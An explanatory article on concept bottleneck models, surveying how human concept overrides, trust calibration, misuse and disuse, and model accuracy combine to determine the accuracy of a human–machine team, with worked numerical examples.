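# Does a more accurate model make a more accurate human-machine team? Trust, misuse and human corrections of a model's concepts

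## What is a concept-level override, and whose accuracy does it change?

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a machine-learning model that first predicts concepts, which are features a person can name, such as a bone spur on a knee x-ray or a striped chest on a bird. It then computes a label from those concepts alone. The design is meant for cases in which a person makes the final decision, such as when a radiologist consults a model before grading a patient's arthritis. If she disagrees with a predicted concept, she can change it and see whether the model's label changes too. Changing a concept in this way is an override, which most of the research literature calls an "intervention".

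Computer-vision researchers built models of this kind for faces and animals as early as 2009, but ordinary neural networks, which go straight from pixels to label, soon became more accurate. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived the design with modern networks in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. Their models matched the accuracy of ordinary networks on knee x-rays and came fairly close on bird species. The literature has grown quickly since. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) surveyed 123 papers in *Measuring What Matters* and found that 72 used the same collection of bird photographs, CUB, which is why so much of the evidence concerns birds.

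### How an override works

A CBM has two parts. The concept encoder, g, takes an input x, such as a photograph, and produces a list of concept values c. The task predictor, f, takes c and produces the label. The whole model is therefore f(g(x)), and the concept values are the only information f receives about the photograph. Training requires examples with both concept labels and final labels, but the trained model needs only the photograph.

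An override replaces one or more values in c, and the model runs f again on the edited list. This can change the label because a CBM computes the label only from the concepts. Koh and colleagues point out that a network can instead predict concepts and label side by side from the same image, and then editing a concept doesn't change the label.

The edit changes a number inside the model for one case. It doesn't change the encoder, so the encoder can make the same mistake on the next photograph unless a developer retrains it.

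### A worked example

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, asked several hundred people to decide whether a photograph showed a Le Conte's sparrow or a Savannah sparrow. Their model uses six concepts. Three are enough here, with made-up weights that keep the sums short. Each concept has the value +1 if present and −1 if absent, and f is linear:

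score = 2.0 × (striped chest) + 0.4 × (white throat) − 1.2 × (warm-coloured eyebrow)

A score of zero or more gives the label Savannah, and a negative score gives Le Conte's. The signs follow the study, where stripes and a white throat point to Savannah and a warm-coloured eyebrow points to Le Conte's.

Both photographs in the table show a Savannah sparrow with a striped chest, a white throat and no warm colour in the eyebrow. The encoder misses the stripes in both photographs, and in photograph B it also misses the white throat.

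| | Striped chest | White throat | Warm eyebrow | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, as predicted | −1 (wrong) | +1 | −1 | −2.0 + 0.4 + 1.2 = −0.4 | Le Conte's |
| A, chest overridden | +1 | +1 | −1 | 2.0 + 0.4 + 1.2 = 3.6 | Savannah |
| B, as predicted | −1 (wrong) | −1 (wrong) | −1 | −2.0 − 0.4 + 1.2 = −1.2 | Le Conte's |
| B, throat overridden | −1 (wrong) | +1 | −1 | −2.0 + 0.4 + 1.2 = −0.4 | Le Conte's |

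On photograph A one click corrects the label, but on photograph B the label stays wrong even after the person correctly changes a concept. Flipping a concept moves the score by twice that concept's weight, which is 4.0 for the chest and only 0.8 for the throat, and the label changes only if the score crosses zero. The chest's weight is larger than the other two concepts' weights combined, so correcting the throat can never change the label.

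The encoder in the sparrow study gives each concept a graded value between −1 and +1. A click replaces that value with the full value of the opposite sign, so a concept at −0.5 jumps to +1, and a second click restores the −0.5. Because the values are graded, two photographs with the same concepts switched on can receive different labels, and Bogani and colleagues warned their participants about this.

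Overrides that don't change the model's label seem to be common. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), clinicians looking at skin lesions made 93 overrides, and 14 of them changed the label. Among people playing blackjack with a model's advice, 29 of 243 overrides did. The researchers took the clinicians' figures as a sign that the model was insensitive to the concepts people chose to edit. That is probably part of the explanation, but participants edited concepts with sliders, and only 44 of the clinicians' 93 overrides moved a concept all the way from present to absent or back. Some of the rest may have been too small to change the label.

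One response is to direct people to the concepts that matter. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure that picks which concept to ask about next. It scores a concept higher if the encoder is unsure of it and if knowing it would change the label's score, then subtracts the cost of asking.

### Four accuracies

After correcting the throat in photograph B, the person still has to give an answer. The model's label is still Le Conte's, but she may see the stripes and answer Savannah, in which case her decision is right and the model is wrong. The reverse can happen on photograph A, where the override corrects the label but she may keep her own wrong first guess. The model's label after an override and the person's decision therefore have separate accuracies. The person alone and the model alone also each have an accuracy, and the sparrow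 study gives values for all four.

| Accuracy | Whose answer counts | Sparrow study |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | The person's, with no model | 73% |
| Model alone | The model's label before any override | 80% |
| Model after overrides | The model's recomputed label | 100%, with all concepts set to the dataset's own values |
| Team | The person's final decision, with the model's help | 83% |

The 80% comes from the study's design, in which each participant saw eight photographs that the model labelled correctly and two that it labelled incorrectly. The model scored 81.4% on the full set of 59 test photographs. The team figure comes from the participants who could override concepts.

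The 100% is an upper bound that Bogani and colleagues obtained by feeding f the concept labels that come with the dataset. An override like this, taken from the dataset with no person involved, is a simulated correction. This one is especially generous because CUB attaches its concept labels to the species, not to the individual photograph, and the researchers chose six concepts on which the two species differ. Any one of those labels is therefore enough to identify the bird, but a person judging a concept by eye doesn't have them.

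The people who could make corrections ended up at 83%, although the jump from 80% to 100% would, on its own, suggest that human correction helps a great deal.

### Why the model's figure stands in for the team's

Researchers nonetheless often present a model's accuracy after overrides as evidence about people and models working together, partly because it is convenient to measure. They can use a dataset with concept labels to simulate thousands of corrections with almost no effort, whereas measuring a team means recruiting people, paying them and recording what they decide.

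Habit is another. To imitate an expert who fixes the model's mistakes, Koh and colleagues used what they called an oracle, a procedure that looks up the true value of any concept. They called their bird results optimistic, since the procedure assumes that experts never misjudge a concept. They also wrote that their x-ray results "hint" that a radiologist with the model might outperform either alone, and that showing this would take more careful human studies. Later work kept using the oracle but mostly left out these caveats. Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, formalized the practice as a measure called intervenability, the average drop in the model's prediction error when someone or something edits its concepts. The editor can be a human, but the measure still covers only the model's prediction, not the editor's decision.

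The wording of some papers hides the fact that a dataset or a program stands in for the person. Chauhan and colleagues describe a system that queries "a human collaborator", but in their tests the answers come from the dataset. In the "human intervention" section of *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), a program takes the top-ranked concept of the image's true class, adds it to the model's description of the image and runs the classifier again. This tests whether the classifier responds to concepts, but it can't show what a user would achieve, because choosing the concept requires already knowing the image's true class.

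There is also a respectable argument for the substitution. Suppose a person can judge the concepts but not the label. Plenty of people can see whether a bird has stripes and have no idea which sparrow has them. Such a person might sensibly check the concepts and accept whatever label comes out, and if she always does so, team accuracy equals the accuracy of the model after her overrides, by definition. Skirzyński and colleagues build their test of "decision support" on roughly this picture. They define decision support as help for experts who make the final decision, and they suggest that experts can verify concepts and delegate the rest to the model. Their measure of success is then

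gain = (share of cases where the CBM's label is right after overrides) − (share where an ordinary network's label is right)

It does not include the expert's final decision. The simulated expert judges each concept correctly 80% of the time, which is more realistic than an oracle, but never rejects a label.

The argument holds only to the extent that people let the model choose the label, and in many settings they have no reason to. Participants in the sparrow study got 73% right without any help, after seeing three example photographs of each species, so they had their own views, and dermatologists and radiologists have far stronger ones. People also fail to correct some concepts and miscorrect others, and they follow some wrong labels (misuse) and reject some right ones (disuse). Furby and colleagues therefore calculated both the model's accuracy after the overrides their participants actually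 made and, separately, the accuracy of the participants' decisions.

### Beating the person and beating both

Once someone has measured team accuracy, there remains the matter of what to compare it with. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, use two standards. A team that does better than the person alone shows "human augmentation". A team that does better than both the person alone and the model alone shows "human–AI synergy", which other researchers call complementarity. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, write the stricter standard in terms of error:

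team error < min(person's error, model's error)

A person can meet the weaker standard simply by copying a model that is more accurate than she is. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* asks why she should then be involved at all, legal and ethical reasons aside. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) found this pattern in eight earlier studies that had reported benefits from explaining a model's advice. In one of them, people predicting house prices were off by $331,000 on average when working alone and by $232,000 with the model's help, while the model alone was off by $200,000.

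Augmentation is still the right standard where the law or safety rules out full automation. Complementarity also has a weakness, as Ferrario and colleagues note, because it is purely relative. A team that is right 55% of the time meets it if the person alone is right 50% of the time and the model alone 52%, even though 55% is too low for a task like reading x-rays.

The sparrow team meets the stricter standard on the raw numbers, with 83% against 73% and 80%. Its margin over the model is three points, and the study's statistical tests compare groups of participants with one another, not the team with the model.

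### The question

People can help make a CBM more accurate in two ways. They can override its concepts case by case, or a developer can use their corrections to retrain the encoder so that it stops missing stripes. Either way, the gain appears first in the model's labels, and the question is whether the team's accuracy also rises.

A team's accuracy need not closely follow its model's, because equally accurate models can be part of teams with very different accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same interface and the same model accuracy, 73%, for several tasks. On spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and the team 69%, so the team did worse than the model alone. On classifying birds, people alone scored 81% and the team 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues guess that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust the model. If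 they are right, how much a team gains from a better model depends partly on whether the person can tell a good label from a bad one.

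## What do misuse, disuse and calibrated trust mean?

A person who can override a model's concepts still has to judge when the model is right. Pilots and plant operators faced the same problem with autopilots and automatic controllers long before CBMs existed. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have investigated it since at least the 1970s, and much of the vocabulary for describing how people use AI models comes from their research.

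### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley reviewed this research and divided it into the use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. Use is an operator's own choice to switch a machine on or off. Trust, mental workload and risk influence that choice, but it is hard to predict because these factors interact and people differ greatly.

Misuse is over-reliance on automation. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. According to Parasuraman and Riley, misuse can take the form of poor monitoring or biased decisions. How well people monitor a machine depends on their workload, how reliable and consistent the machine is, and how easily they can notice a change in its status.

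Disuse means neglecting or underusing automation. Some paper mill operators, for instance, rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. False alarms are a common cause, and they often happen because the alarm's designers did not allow for how rare the danger is. Suppose that 10 flights in 1,000 have a certain fault, and that a detector catches 9 of them but also goes off on 5% of the other 990. The detector gives about 50 false alarms and 9 real ones. It is right on about 95% of flights, yet a pilot who hears the alarm will usually find nothing wrong and may well start to ignore it.

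Abuse occurs when designers or managers automate a function without enough regard for how people will then perform, so the operator is left with whatever the machine doesn't do. Abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse. A hospital that installed a CBM and just assumed that its radiologists would catch the model's mistakes would arguably be an example.

Whether reliance on an aid counts as misuse or disuse depends on what the person should have done, which can be judged in more than one way. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) starts from a rational decision maker, who relies on an aid when doing so brings the better result. Its experiments, however, classify each mistake separately, as misuse if the aid was wrong and disuse if the aid was right. Someone who is right 70% of the time and always follows a model that is right 95% of the time is behaving sensibly,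 but on a case-by-case count she still misuses it in one case out of twenty.

### Trust and reliance

Lee and See treat trust as one cause of reliance. They define it as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The agent can be a person or a machine. Other researchers had defined trust as a willingness to act, or as the resulting behaviour. Lee and See object that this confuses trust with other things that affect behaviour, such as workload and self-confidence.

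To separate trust from behaviour, they borrow a sequence from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still run the plant by hand because she has no time to set the controller up. A clinician may doubt a model's label but follow it because checking every concept would take too long. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor substitute for a record of what people decided.

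Trust depends on what people know about the machine, which Lee and See sort into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the machine does, including its track record. Process is how it works and whether its algorithm suits the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it for that. People also infer one from another, for example by guessing how a machine works from its track record. Trust based on several of these is more robust than trust based on only one, but it weakens when they are inconsistent with each other.

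Lee and See conclude that trust in automation depends on whatever information is available and has no fixed stages. Bonnie Muir, one of the first researchers to study the subject, predicted in 1987 that trust would begin with a track record and end in something like faith. In a later experiment with Neville Moray, she found the opposite order. Operators who had read a description of the automation's purpose started out with a lot of faith in it, before they had seen much of its performance.

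### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See draw a graph to show when trust is appropriate, with the machine's capability on the horizontal axis and the person's trust on the vertical axis. They call trust calibrated when it matches capability, which happens on the diagonal. Points above the diagonal represent overtrust, which may lead to misuse, and points below it represent distrust, which may lead to disuse.

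The graph has no units, but made-up numbers make it easier to follow. Suppose trust is the share of cases in which a person expects a model to be right. Some researchers define it roughly this way, as a perceived probability.

| | Model is right in | Person expects it to be right in | Position on the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 60% of cases | 70% of cases | Overtrust, by 10 points |
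| After retraining | 90% of cases | 75% of cases | Distrust, by 15 points |

Accuracy rises by 30 points in this example and trust by only 5. Lee and See would call this poor resolution, where a large range of capability corresponds to a small range of trust. The person starts by trusting the model too much and ends by trusting it too little, although her opinion of it has hardly changed. Good resolution doesn't guarantee good calibration. Someone who always overestimated the model's accuracy by ten points would notice every improvement and still overtrust it.

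Specificity is how closely a person's trust is tied to a particular part of the machine or a particular moment. With high functional specificity, she trusts each function according to how well it works. With low functional specificity, she applies one opinion of the whole system to every part. With high temporal specificity, her trust changes as the machine's capability changes from moment to moment, including changes caused by conditions such as bad weather.

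Trust usually lags behind such changes. Lee and See report that a fault affects trust most strongly at first and that the effect then fades exponentially. In its simplest form,

effect remaining after time t = initial effect × e^(−t/τ)

where τ, the time constant, sets how slowly trust adjusts. After one time constant about 37% of the effect remains, and after three about 5%. A large τ therefore means low temporal specificity.

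Specificity matters because calibration to a model's overall accuracy does not help with any particular case. Someone who correctly believes that a model is right 80% of the time has perfectly calibrated trust in the model as a whole. But if she follows every label, she will also be right 80% of the time. To do better, she needs some idea of where the model goes wrong.

### Watching a machine that is usually right

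People sometimes miss a machine's mistakes because they stop looking for them. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) studied this with 40 people, who spent four half-hour sessions on a simple flight simulator. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives more detail on what appears to be the first of that paper's two experiments, which involved 24 people.

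Participants tracked a target with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand, while a program monitored four gauges for malfunctions. Each ten-minute block had 16 malfunctions. When the program missed one, the participant had ten seconds to notice it and press a key. The experimenters told participants beforehand that the program was not completely reliable.

The program's reliability stayed constant for one group. It caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions (87.5%) for half of this group and 9 (56.25%) for the other half. For the second group, reliability alternated between these two levels in ten-minute blocks. The groups did not differ significantly in the first block. In every later block, the people with variable reliability caught significantly more of the malfunctions that the program had missed. They were catching over 80% after the fourth block, while the constant group's rate stayed low.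 The experimenters then switched the program off for the last 20 minutes, and the constant group improved but did not catch up.

Researchers call this kind of inattention complacency. Surprisingly, within the constant group, people whose program missed 7 malfunctions in 16 were not significantly more alert than people whose program missed 2. The subgroups were small, so the experiment may have failed to detect a difference. If the result is right, though, a machine's consistency affects people's vigilance more than its accuracy does.

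Complacency also depended on having other tasks. When people only had to monitor the gauges, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not reliability was constant.

It is also not simply a trait of people who like machines. Lee and See cite a study in which people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire caught 53.4% of the failures when reliability was constant, compared with 18.7% for low scorers. They suggest that people who trust readily may also be better at adjusting their trust, but say this needs further investigation.

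Unlike a CBM, the gauge program automatically repaired the malfunctions it caught, so its successes counted in full even if the operator paid no attention. When a person makes the final decision, a CBM's correct label counts only if she follows it.

### Comparing the machine with oneself

In experiments published in 1992 and 1994, John Lee and Neville Moray let operators choose how much to automate. According to Dzindolet and colleagues, participants ran a simulated orange-juice pasteurization plant for two hours a day over three days. They could control each of the plant's three subsystems by hand or leave it to the automation, and one subsystem failed from time to time. At the end of each session, participants rated their trust in the automation and their confidence in doing the job manually.

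Reliance depended on ratings of both trust and self-confidence. People with high self-confidence and low trust tended to use manual control, while people with low self-confidence tended to use the automatic controller. Trust fell after a fault and recovered gradually. According to Lee and See, an equation that allowed for gradual change accounted for 60% to 86% of the variance in reliance.

Dzindolet and colleagues instead stress that participants rarely changed who controlled a subsystem during a session, even after it failed. These accounts are compatible if people are slow to change how much they rely on automation, as Lee and See say they are. An operator who has gone back to manual control also can't see how the automatic pump would have performed, which Lee and See think may be one reason trust didn't fully recover when the automation improved.

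People are not very good at comparing themselves with a machine. Lee and See mention an experiment in which the automation copied the participants' own behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did, yet participants still had more confidence in themselves than in the automation.

Dzindolet and colleagues found a stronger version of this. They showed students about 200 photographs of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post, for three quarters of a second each. About half contained a soldier, sometimes well camouflaged, and the students had to say whether one was there. A "contrast detector" gave its answer after the student had answered. At the end, the students chose whether to be paid for their own answers or the detector's on ten randomly chosen photographs, at 50 cents in cafeteria coupons per correct answer. Even among those who had just learned that the detector had done far better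 than they had, 81% chose their own answers.

One explanation is that people expect too much of a machine and then react badly to its mistakes. Before starting, students predicted that the detector would make about 14 errors in 200 slides and that a previous participant would make about 46. Later work by the same group, which Lee and See cite, found that people who expect automation to be perfect may stop using it once they find it is imperfect.

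This probably doesn't fully explain the 81%. In one of the experiments, 23% of participants explained their choice by saying they trusted the detector less than themselves. Others felt obliged to rely on themselves, and one student wrote that being paid for their own performance seemed more "fair". That reason for turning down the detector's earnings has little to do with the detector's accuracy. Feedback about the detector's better performance, given after each slide or at the end, reduced disuse.

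The pattern was different when students saw the detector's answer before giving their own. Their estimated probability of error was .27 when the detector was wrong and .13 when it was right, whether the detector's overall accuracy was 60%, 75% or 90%. Dzindolet and colleagues read this as more misuse than disuse, and suggest that seeing an answer first tempts people to skip their own search. The figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often the same students would have erred alone. A student who errs on 20% of slides unaided, and is swayed equally by good and bad advice, would produce the same numbers.

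Early advice doesn't always lead to misuse. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, an aid gave a yes-or-no judgement on every trial, with an estimate of its certainty. Its sensitivity, a standard measure of how well a detector separates real signals from noise, was 3. That corresponds to about 93% correct if the aid favours neither answer and both are equally common. Yet the human-aid teams performed close to the least efficient of the mathematical models used for comparison, and people used the aid's help much less effectively than pairs of people used each other's. The researchers interpreted this as strong disuse.

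Dzindolet and colleagues propose that people decide whether to use an aid by comparing how reliable it seems with how reliable they think they are. If so, greater accuracy would increase use only once people believed the aid was better than they were. This would help explain why people relied more on a more reliable aid in some studies but not in others.

### How accurate does an aid have to be?

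Researchers have also looked for the accuracy below which an aid does more harm than good. The usual figure is 70%, from a 2007 analysis by Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon. They collected 35 comparisons from 16 studies in which people did a task with and without an imperfect aid.

Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) explain in *Separation Management* how Wickens and Dixon arrived at the 70% figure. Wickens and Dixon scored each comparison as 1 if the aid significantly improved performance, −1 if it significantly worsened performance and 0 if there was no significant difference, with 2 or −2 in a few special cases. They then fitted a straight line relating the scores to the aids' reliability. The line crossed zero at 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

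Rein and colleagues, who were evaluating software that warns air traffic controllers of possible conflicts between aircraft, repeated the analysis with 34 comparisons from 12 studies. They used the size of each effect instead of its statistical significance, and obtained

d = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

Here d is the difference between aided and unaided performance, measured in standard deviations, and a positive value means that the aid helped. The line crosses zero at 4.64 / 7.11, or about 65%. On average, people got more help from more reliable aids. The predicted d is about 1.0 for an aid that is right 80% of the time and about 1.8 for one that is right 90% of the time.

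The crossing point is very uncertain. The line explains only 24% of the variation in the effects, and the confidence interval runs from 39% to 72%. In one visual search study, an aid with 67% reliability greatly improved performance, with d at about 3. In a flight simulation, an aid with 60% reliability seriously harmed it, with d below −2, when all the aid's errors were false alarms. Only two of the twelve studies found any negative effects, and both came from the same research group and used similar tasks. Without those two studies, there would be no crossing point to estimate. Treating 70% as a rule for a new kind of aid would be unwise.

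Even a reliable threshold would only mark where augmentation begins. An aid could be well above it and the team could still be less accurate than the aid alone.

### Applying the terms to overrides

None of these experiments involved concepts, so applying their terms to a CBM is an inference. Their findings also may not hold for modern models. The terms still seem to fit, especially functional specificity, because a CBM consists of parts that a person can judge separately.

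Suppose a bird model detects a white throat correctly in 95% of photographs and a crested head in only 60%. A person with good functional specificity accepts the throat value unless it looks clearly wrong, and checks the crest every time. Another person thinks the model gets about 78% of concepts right. That is the right average for these two concepts, but she trusts the throat detector too little and the crest detector too much, so she may override correct throat values and leave wrong crest values alone. How much these mistakes matter depends on the weight each concept has in the label.

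It may be easier to develop this kind of trust in concepts than in labels. A person can compare "white throat" with the photograph at once, but she may never find out which species the bird was. She can also keep seeing the model's output when she doesn't rely on it, unlike the operator who has switched off an automatic pump. However, an encoder doesn't change between retrainings, so its average reliability may stay fairly constant for months, and constant reliability made people complacent in the flight simulator. The risk of complacency is probably greater for someone who checks dozens of concepts under time pressure than for someone who checks six and has nothing else to do.

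Low resolution would matter most after a developer retrains the encoder with people's corrections. If the model's accuracy rises from 80% to 90% but a user's trust barely changes, she may keep rejecting about as many labels as before, including many that are now right. Low temporal specificity would have a similar effect until she had seen enough of the new model to change her mind.

People can also handle a concept well and still misuse the label. In the sparrow example, someone might correct the throat in photograph B and then accept Le Conte's. Someone else might correctly answer Savannah without making any overrides. The number of overrides is therefore a poor measure of how much people rely on the model.

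Unlike label-only support, the concepts also give people what Lee and See call process information. This could make trust sturdier, since it would no longer depend only on the model's record. It could also damage trust if the process seems inconsistent. For instance, two photographs with the same concepts switched on might get different labels, and a user who doesn't know that concept values are graded might decide that the model is unreliable.

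The older framework deals less with how an override changes the machine's output. In *Trusting Automation* (2023), Erin Chiou and Lee argue that research has concentrated on calibrating people's trust and has neglected how people and increasingly capable automation affect each other. Their revised framework aims to support a continuing process of trusting, with automation that responds to the people who use it.

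A CBM is responsive in this sense only within a single case, so a person who has corrected the same mistake on ten photographs in a row may not find it very responsive. She still needs calibrated trust in the label, because the model recomputes it even when her correction is wrong.

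## How can a more accurate model leave the team no better off?

A person who works with a model has to follow its correct labels and reject its wrong ones. A more accurate model gives her fewer wrong labels. How much that helps the team depends on how well she handled each kind of label with the old model, and on whether she handles them as well with the new one.

### Splitting the team's accuracy

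Let p be model accuracy, the share of cases in which the model's label is right. Let r be the team's accuracy on those cases, and s its accuracy on the cases in which the label is wrong. Out of 100 cases, the model is right on 100p, and the team answers a fraction r of them correctly. It also answers correctly a fraction s of the other 100(1 − p). Adding these and dividing by 100 gives team accuracy, T:

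T = p·r + (1 − p)·s

This is arithmetic and holds for any team. For a CBM, p has to describe the label the person sees when she decides, which is the label after her overrides.

When the label is right, a wrong final answer means the person rejected the label, so 1 − r is the disuse rate. When the label is wrong and there are only two possible answers, as with the two sparrows, a wrong final answer means she followed the label, so 1 − s is the misuse rate. With three or more possible answers, she might reject a wrong label and pick another wrong answer, so 1 − s can overstate misuse.

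The figures in this table are made up.

| | p | r | s | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 80% | 90% | 60% | 72.0 + 12.0 = 84.0% |
| Better model, same behaviour | 88% | 90% | 60% | 79.2 + 7.2 = 86.4% |
| Better model, less watchful people | 88% | 91% | 25% | 80.1 + 3.0 = 83.1% |

In the second row, the model gains 8 points but the team gains only 2.4, because people were already catching most of the model's errors. When a label changes from wrong to right, the team's chance of a correct answer rises only from 60% to 90%.

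The team also stops beating the model. With the original model, people caught 12 errors per 100 cases and wrongly rejected 8 right labels, which put the team 4 points ahead of the model. With the better model, they catch 7.2 errors and wrongly reject 8.8 right labels, which puts the team 1.6 points behind. People are as careful as before, but they have fewer errors to catch and more right labels to reject by mistake.

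In the third row, people follow almost every label the model gives. They reject slightly fewer right labels, but they catch only 3 of the 12 remaining errors, so the team's accuracy ends up about a point lower than it was at the start. With r at 91%, the better model leaves the team worse off whenever s is below about 33%.

### Pass-through

Pass-through is the change in team accuracy divided by the change in model accuracy that accompanied it. In the second row it is 2.4 / 8 = 0.30, and in the third it is about −0.1. If r and s don't change, pass-through always equals r − s, which here is 0.90 − 0.60. If they do change, their effects come on top:

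change in T = (r − s) × (change in p) + (new p) × (change in r) + (1 − new p) × (change in s)

For the third row, this gives 2.4 + 0.9 − 4.2 = −0.9 points. The drop in watchfulness removes more points than the better model adds.

Low pass-through can mean that a team already catches most of the model's errors. A team that follows every right label and catches every error has r = s = 1. It is always right, so a better model can't improve its accuracy and pass-through is zero. Someone who follows every label without looking has r = 1 and s = 0, so her pass-through is 1. Her accuracy rises by the same amount as the model's because she corrects none of its errors. A pass-through figure is therefore hard to interpret without T, r and s.

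Pass-through is also easy to confuse with a similar ratio, which compares having a model with having none rather than a better model with a worse one. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) evaluates software that helps people review the judgments courts issue when a defendant doesn't respond. It divides the team's accuracy gain over unaided people by the software's lead over them, and for most legal requirements the ratio was above 1. In the sparrow study it is (83 − 73) / (80 − 73), or about 1.4. A team can have a high value of this ratio and still gain little from a more accurate model.

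### Which errors does the better model fix?

Because r and s are averages over many cases, they can change even if people treat each case as before. The original model makes 20 errors in 100 cases, and people catch 12 of them. Suppose a developer fixes 8 of the 20 errors.

| Errors fixed | r | s | T | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 60% | 84% | – |
| 8 that people were catching | 91% | 33% | 84% | 0 |
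| 8 that people were missing | 91% | 100% | 92% | 1 |

If people were already catching all 8, the team still gets 84 cases right, although s drops from 60% to 33% because the remaining errors are mostly hard to spot. Someone who saw only that drop might conclude that people had become complacent. If people were missing all 8, the team gains as much as the model does.

This matters for overrides because a person can only correct a concept error that she notices. If she sees the striped chest and knows that stripes mean Savannah, she would have rejected the label Le Conte's anyway, so her override raises the model's accuracy but not the team's. An override is probably worth more to someone who can judge the concepts but not the label than to an expert who can judge both, because it can give her an answer she didn't have. Retraining, by contrast, may fix errors she would have missed, because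 it can use corrections from other people and other photographs.

Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, treat a related problem mathematically. They describe the evidence in a case as a set of cues and define overlap as the share of the model's cues that the person already has. A person who ignores the overlap counts the shared evidence twice, a mistake economists call correlation neglect.

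Their formula shows that a more accurate model can then make the team less accurate. For example, a person might be right 76% of the time alone and add the model's evidence to her own at full weight, although 90% of it overlaps. With a model no better than guessing, the team stays at 76%. With a model that is right 65% of the time, the team falls to about 75%, and it returns to 76% only when the model reaches about 74%. The harm in this example is small and occurs only while the model is less accurate than the person. Trusting the model less reduces the harm, so some undertrust can help a person who double-counts evidence.

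Double-counting seems to have mattered little in the data Kong and colleagues analysed. The data came from ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions alone and then again after seeing a language model's response. The estimated overlap was 7% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 13% for Meta's smaller Llama-3.1-8b. The larger problem was that workers gave the model's evidence only about a quarter of the weight a perfectly rational person would have.

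Teams using GPT-4o were less accurate than the model alone (85.1% against 88.4%), while teams using Llama roughly matched theirs (79.5% against 78.7%). GPT-4o was 9.7 points more accurate than Llama, but its teams were only 5.6 points more accurate than Llama's, or about 0.6 points for each point of difference between the models. However, the workers who used Llama were also more accurate on their own. Measured as a gain over unaided accuracy, the GPT-4o teams' advantage was 8.1 points, or about 0.8 points for each point of difference between the models.

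### Why people might check less

People may also become less watchful as a model improves, because each check is less likely to find an error. When the error rate falls from 20% to 12%, the share of checks that find an error falls from one in five to about one in eight, but each check takes as long as before. Checking less often can therefore be quite sensible.

An employer might even prefer a less reliable model for this reason. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans analyse a theoretical organisation and find that wanting a person to keep making an effort makes it more likely to invest less in the AI's reliability. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, found that recruiters with a higher-quality AI made less effort and judged applications less accurately. In the flight simulator experiments, however, people with the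 more reliable program were not significantly less alert than people with the less reliable one.

You can't tell whether people have become less watchful from how often they follow the model. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of a model that is right two thirds of the time and people who follow it two thirds of the time. The team is always right if people reject only the model's incorrect labels, but right only a third of the time if they reject only correct ones.

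*On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy* (Schoeffer et al.) points out that two changes to a system can raise accuracy by the same amount while one increases reliance and the other reduces it. In the running example, either raising r to 92.5% or raising s to 70% increases T from 84% to 86%. People follow 80% of labels before either change, 82% after the first and 78% after the second.

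Schoeffer et al. also note that people can become more accurate by following more of a model's labels "blindly", without getting better at telling which labels are right. Suppose there are two possible answers and the model is right 80% of the time. Someone who follows a random 80% of its labels and picks the other answer for the rest is right 68% of the time. Following every label would raise that to 80%. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates the loss due to how often people follow the model from the loss due to which cases they follow it in. It does so by comparing real people with an ideal decision maker who follows the model equally often but picks the best cases in which to do so.

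### Accept or solve

The examples so far use the same r and s for all cases, but people rely on a model more in some cases than in others. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2021), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, studied what this means for training. In their setting, the model gives a label and a confidence, and the person either accepts the label or ignores it and solves the case herself. A right decision adds 1 to the score, a wrong one subtracts β, and solving the case herself subtracts λ for time and effort.

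| | Right decision | Wrong decision |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 1 | −β |
| Solve | 1 − λ | −β − λ |

Suppose the person gets a share a of cases right when she solves them, and the label is right with probability h. On average, accepting is worth h − (1 − h)β, and solving is worth a − (1 − a)β − λ. Accepting is at least as good when

h ≥ c, where c = a − λ/(1 + β)

With λ = 0.5 and β = 1, a person who never errs should accept the model's label when its confidence is at least 75%. The threshold is 65% for someone who is right 90% of the time and 55% for someone who is right 80% of the time. It is below the person's accuracy because solving the task takes effort. If the penalty for a mistake, β, is 5 instead of 1, the threshold for the person who never errs rises to about 92%.

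In the terms used earlier, r = 1 and s = 0 when she accepts the model's label, so pass-through is 1. When she solves the case herself, the label doesn't affect her answer, so r = s = a and pass-through is 0. Improving the model on cases she would solve herself helps her only if it raises the model's confidence above her threshold.

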